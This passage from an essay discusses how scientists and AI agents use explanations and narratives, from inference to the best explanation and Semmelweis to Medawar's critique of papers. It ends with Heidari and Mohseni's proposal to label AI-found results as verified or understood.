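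Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that the objection defeats only poorly formulated versions of the inference. Davey would require scientists to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before choosing the best, so the inference would come fairly late in an inquiry. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires scientists to investigate the whole list of explanations as well as the top entry. An agent can lengthen the list in seconds, which may help, but if every entry comes from the same literature, the list may still omit a possibility that the literature overlooks.

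Language models also pose a problem because they can write an appealing explanation of almost any result. If the additive had lowered the yield, the agent could have written that the additive coats the catalyst particles and blocks the surface where the starting materials meet. That explanation specifies a mechanism and sounds just as plausible. The chemist therefore learns little from the agent's ability to explain a result it had already seen.

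The chemist can learn more by asking for the explanation before the experiment. Lipton notes that philosophers have used inference to the best explanation to show why scientists should give more weight to results a hypothesis predicted than to results it was designed to fit. The chemist could have the agent record its proposed mechanism and what that mechanism predicts, then run the dissolved-catalyst experiment. If the additive had no effect there, the clumping account would have survived a test it could have failed, and the record would show that the prediction came first.

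### What scientists use stories for

An explanation can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true, because it can suggest what to do next. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease, at a hospital with two maternity wards. As Lipton tells the story, Semmelweis considered overcrowding, poor diet and "epidemic influences" in the district, but noticed that almost all the cases were in one ward. Causes that affected both wards equally couldn't explain the difference. Medical students came to that ward, but not the other, straight from performing autopsies. He inferred that they were carrying an infection, so he had them disinfect their hands, and the women stopped catching the fever.

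Semmelweis's reasoning makes a good story, but a machine can choose experiments without one. King describes how Adam, the first Robot Scientist, stored competing hypotheses about yeast in formal logic, selected and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam and Semmelweis both had rival explanations with different consequences, which can be recorded in prose or in a structured form.

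Semmelweis also had to decide that the difference between the wards needed explaining. Ting and colleagues think that current AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding problems worth solving. They also think that narrative helps people find worthwhile problems by showing what is surprising or important. Their evidence is mainly reports from experienced researchers. Their article grew out of a workshop in December 2025, so newer models may do better.

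Narrative has a different use in sciences that reconstruct the past, where researchers must fit together evidence from many places and times. In "Narrative ordering and explanation" (2017), the historian of economics Mary Morgan examined how social scientists use narrative to order the varied materials of a case study. Geologists also need to order varied evidence. De Regt and colleagues describe two groups who studied rivers separately. Geologists used old deposits to work out how rivers abandon one channel for another. Geomorphologists and engineers studied places where a river divides in two, and found that one branch may take more and more of the water until the other is almost dry.

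Early this century, researchers recognised that the second process was an important part of the first. A river builds up its channel until it is higher than the surrounding plain, a flood spills over the side, the flow divides, and the new branch takes most of the water. The old channel becomes the deposit that geologists find. Each group had evidence about part of this sequence, and the narrative connected the parts. Some of the deposits came from well-known historical cases of unstable branches. This evidence mattered because a narrative can connect unrelated events just as smoothly.

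Teachers often use explanations that would fail a rigorous check. Stephen Hawking showed by a difficult calculation that black holes give off radiation, but students usually first hear that pairs of particles appear near the edge of the black hole, with one particle falling in and the other escaping. De Regt and colleagues describe this picture as not very rigorous but intuitive and fruitful, and note that such pictures help introduce newcomers to difficult ideas. Hawking warned readers not to take it too literally. Students could go badly wrong by drawing detailed conclusions from it, but they might make no progress if they started with the full calculation.

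The narrative in a scientific paper has a different defect, which the biologist Peter Medawar described in a 1963 talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" His complaint was that the standard format misrepresents how scientists think, not that they report false facts. A paper gives the results first and leaves their interpretation to the discussion, as if the author had gathered facts with an open mind and then noticed what they meant. Medawar argued that scientists begin with an expectation, which determines what they look at, so he wanted the discussion to come first.

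A language model that learns from such papers can reproduce the misleading order even when no hypothesis guided the work. A paper's story is therefore not reliable evidence of how the work was done, and an agent's log is a better guide to what happened and when. But Medawar wanted scientists to reveal more of their reasoning, and a list of actions alone would omit the expectation that made an observation worth making.

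### Labelling results that nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose recording separately whether a finding is verified and whether it is understood. They call a finding verified if someone has checked it by methods that the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof, and understood if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. A paper with an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why the result holds, and later papers that relied on an unexplained result would have to say so. Funders would pay for work to explain such results, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm and those on which many others depend.

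Under these rules, doctors could use a drug like lithium while researchers tried to explain how it works. In an emergency, researchers could even do the research without trying to understand the results. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically. The researchers would also have to disclose the decision and prioritize explaining the results later. A democratic decision might take longer than an emergency allows, unless people agreed on the rules beforehand.

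The rule about later papers would work best with the kind of structured records that Ma and King propose. If a result that nobody understands supports a second result, which supports a third, the researcher who produced the third may not know that it depends on the first. Software could follow the links between the records and warn her.

The scheme is less helpful with explanations that nobody has checked, because an understood finding must first be a verified one. The two properties can occur separately:

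| | Somebody can explain it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The pairing proof for the sum from 1 to n | A Lean-checked proof that no mathematician has yet followed |
| Not verified | The clumping account of the additive | An agent's unexplained guess |

The clumping account is the kind of output a language model produces most easily, and neither of Heidari and Mohseni's terms covers it. A journal could add a label for a proposed but untested explanation. The chemist's yield and its mechanism would then need separate labels.

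An author asked whether a human can explain a result could truthfully say yes if one specialist can, but Heidari and Mohseni's definition requires understanding that a community shares and passes on to new members. Understanding also comes in degrees, as they acknowledge, so a yes or no will often describe it poorly. And authors may overestimate how well they understand an explanation, as people tend to do.

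Heidari and Mohseni rely on other people to catch false answers in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. Using De Regt's test, those people could ask what would happen if some condition changed. An author who could answer without consulting the model would show more understanding than one who could only summarise the paper.

They describe their own use of AI in detail and hold it to the same standard. Claude worked from Mohseni's outline to draft the section that distinguishes verified findings from understood ones. They think an author's use of AI matters less than whether she can answer for the work without it.
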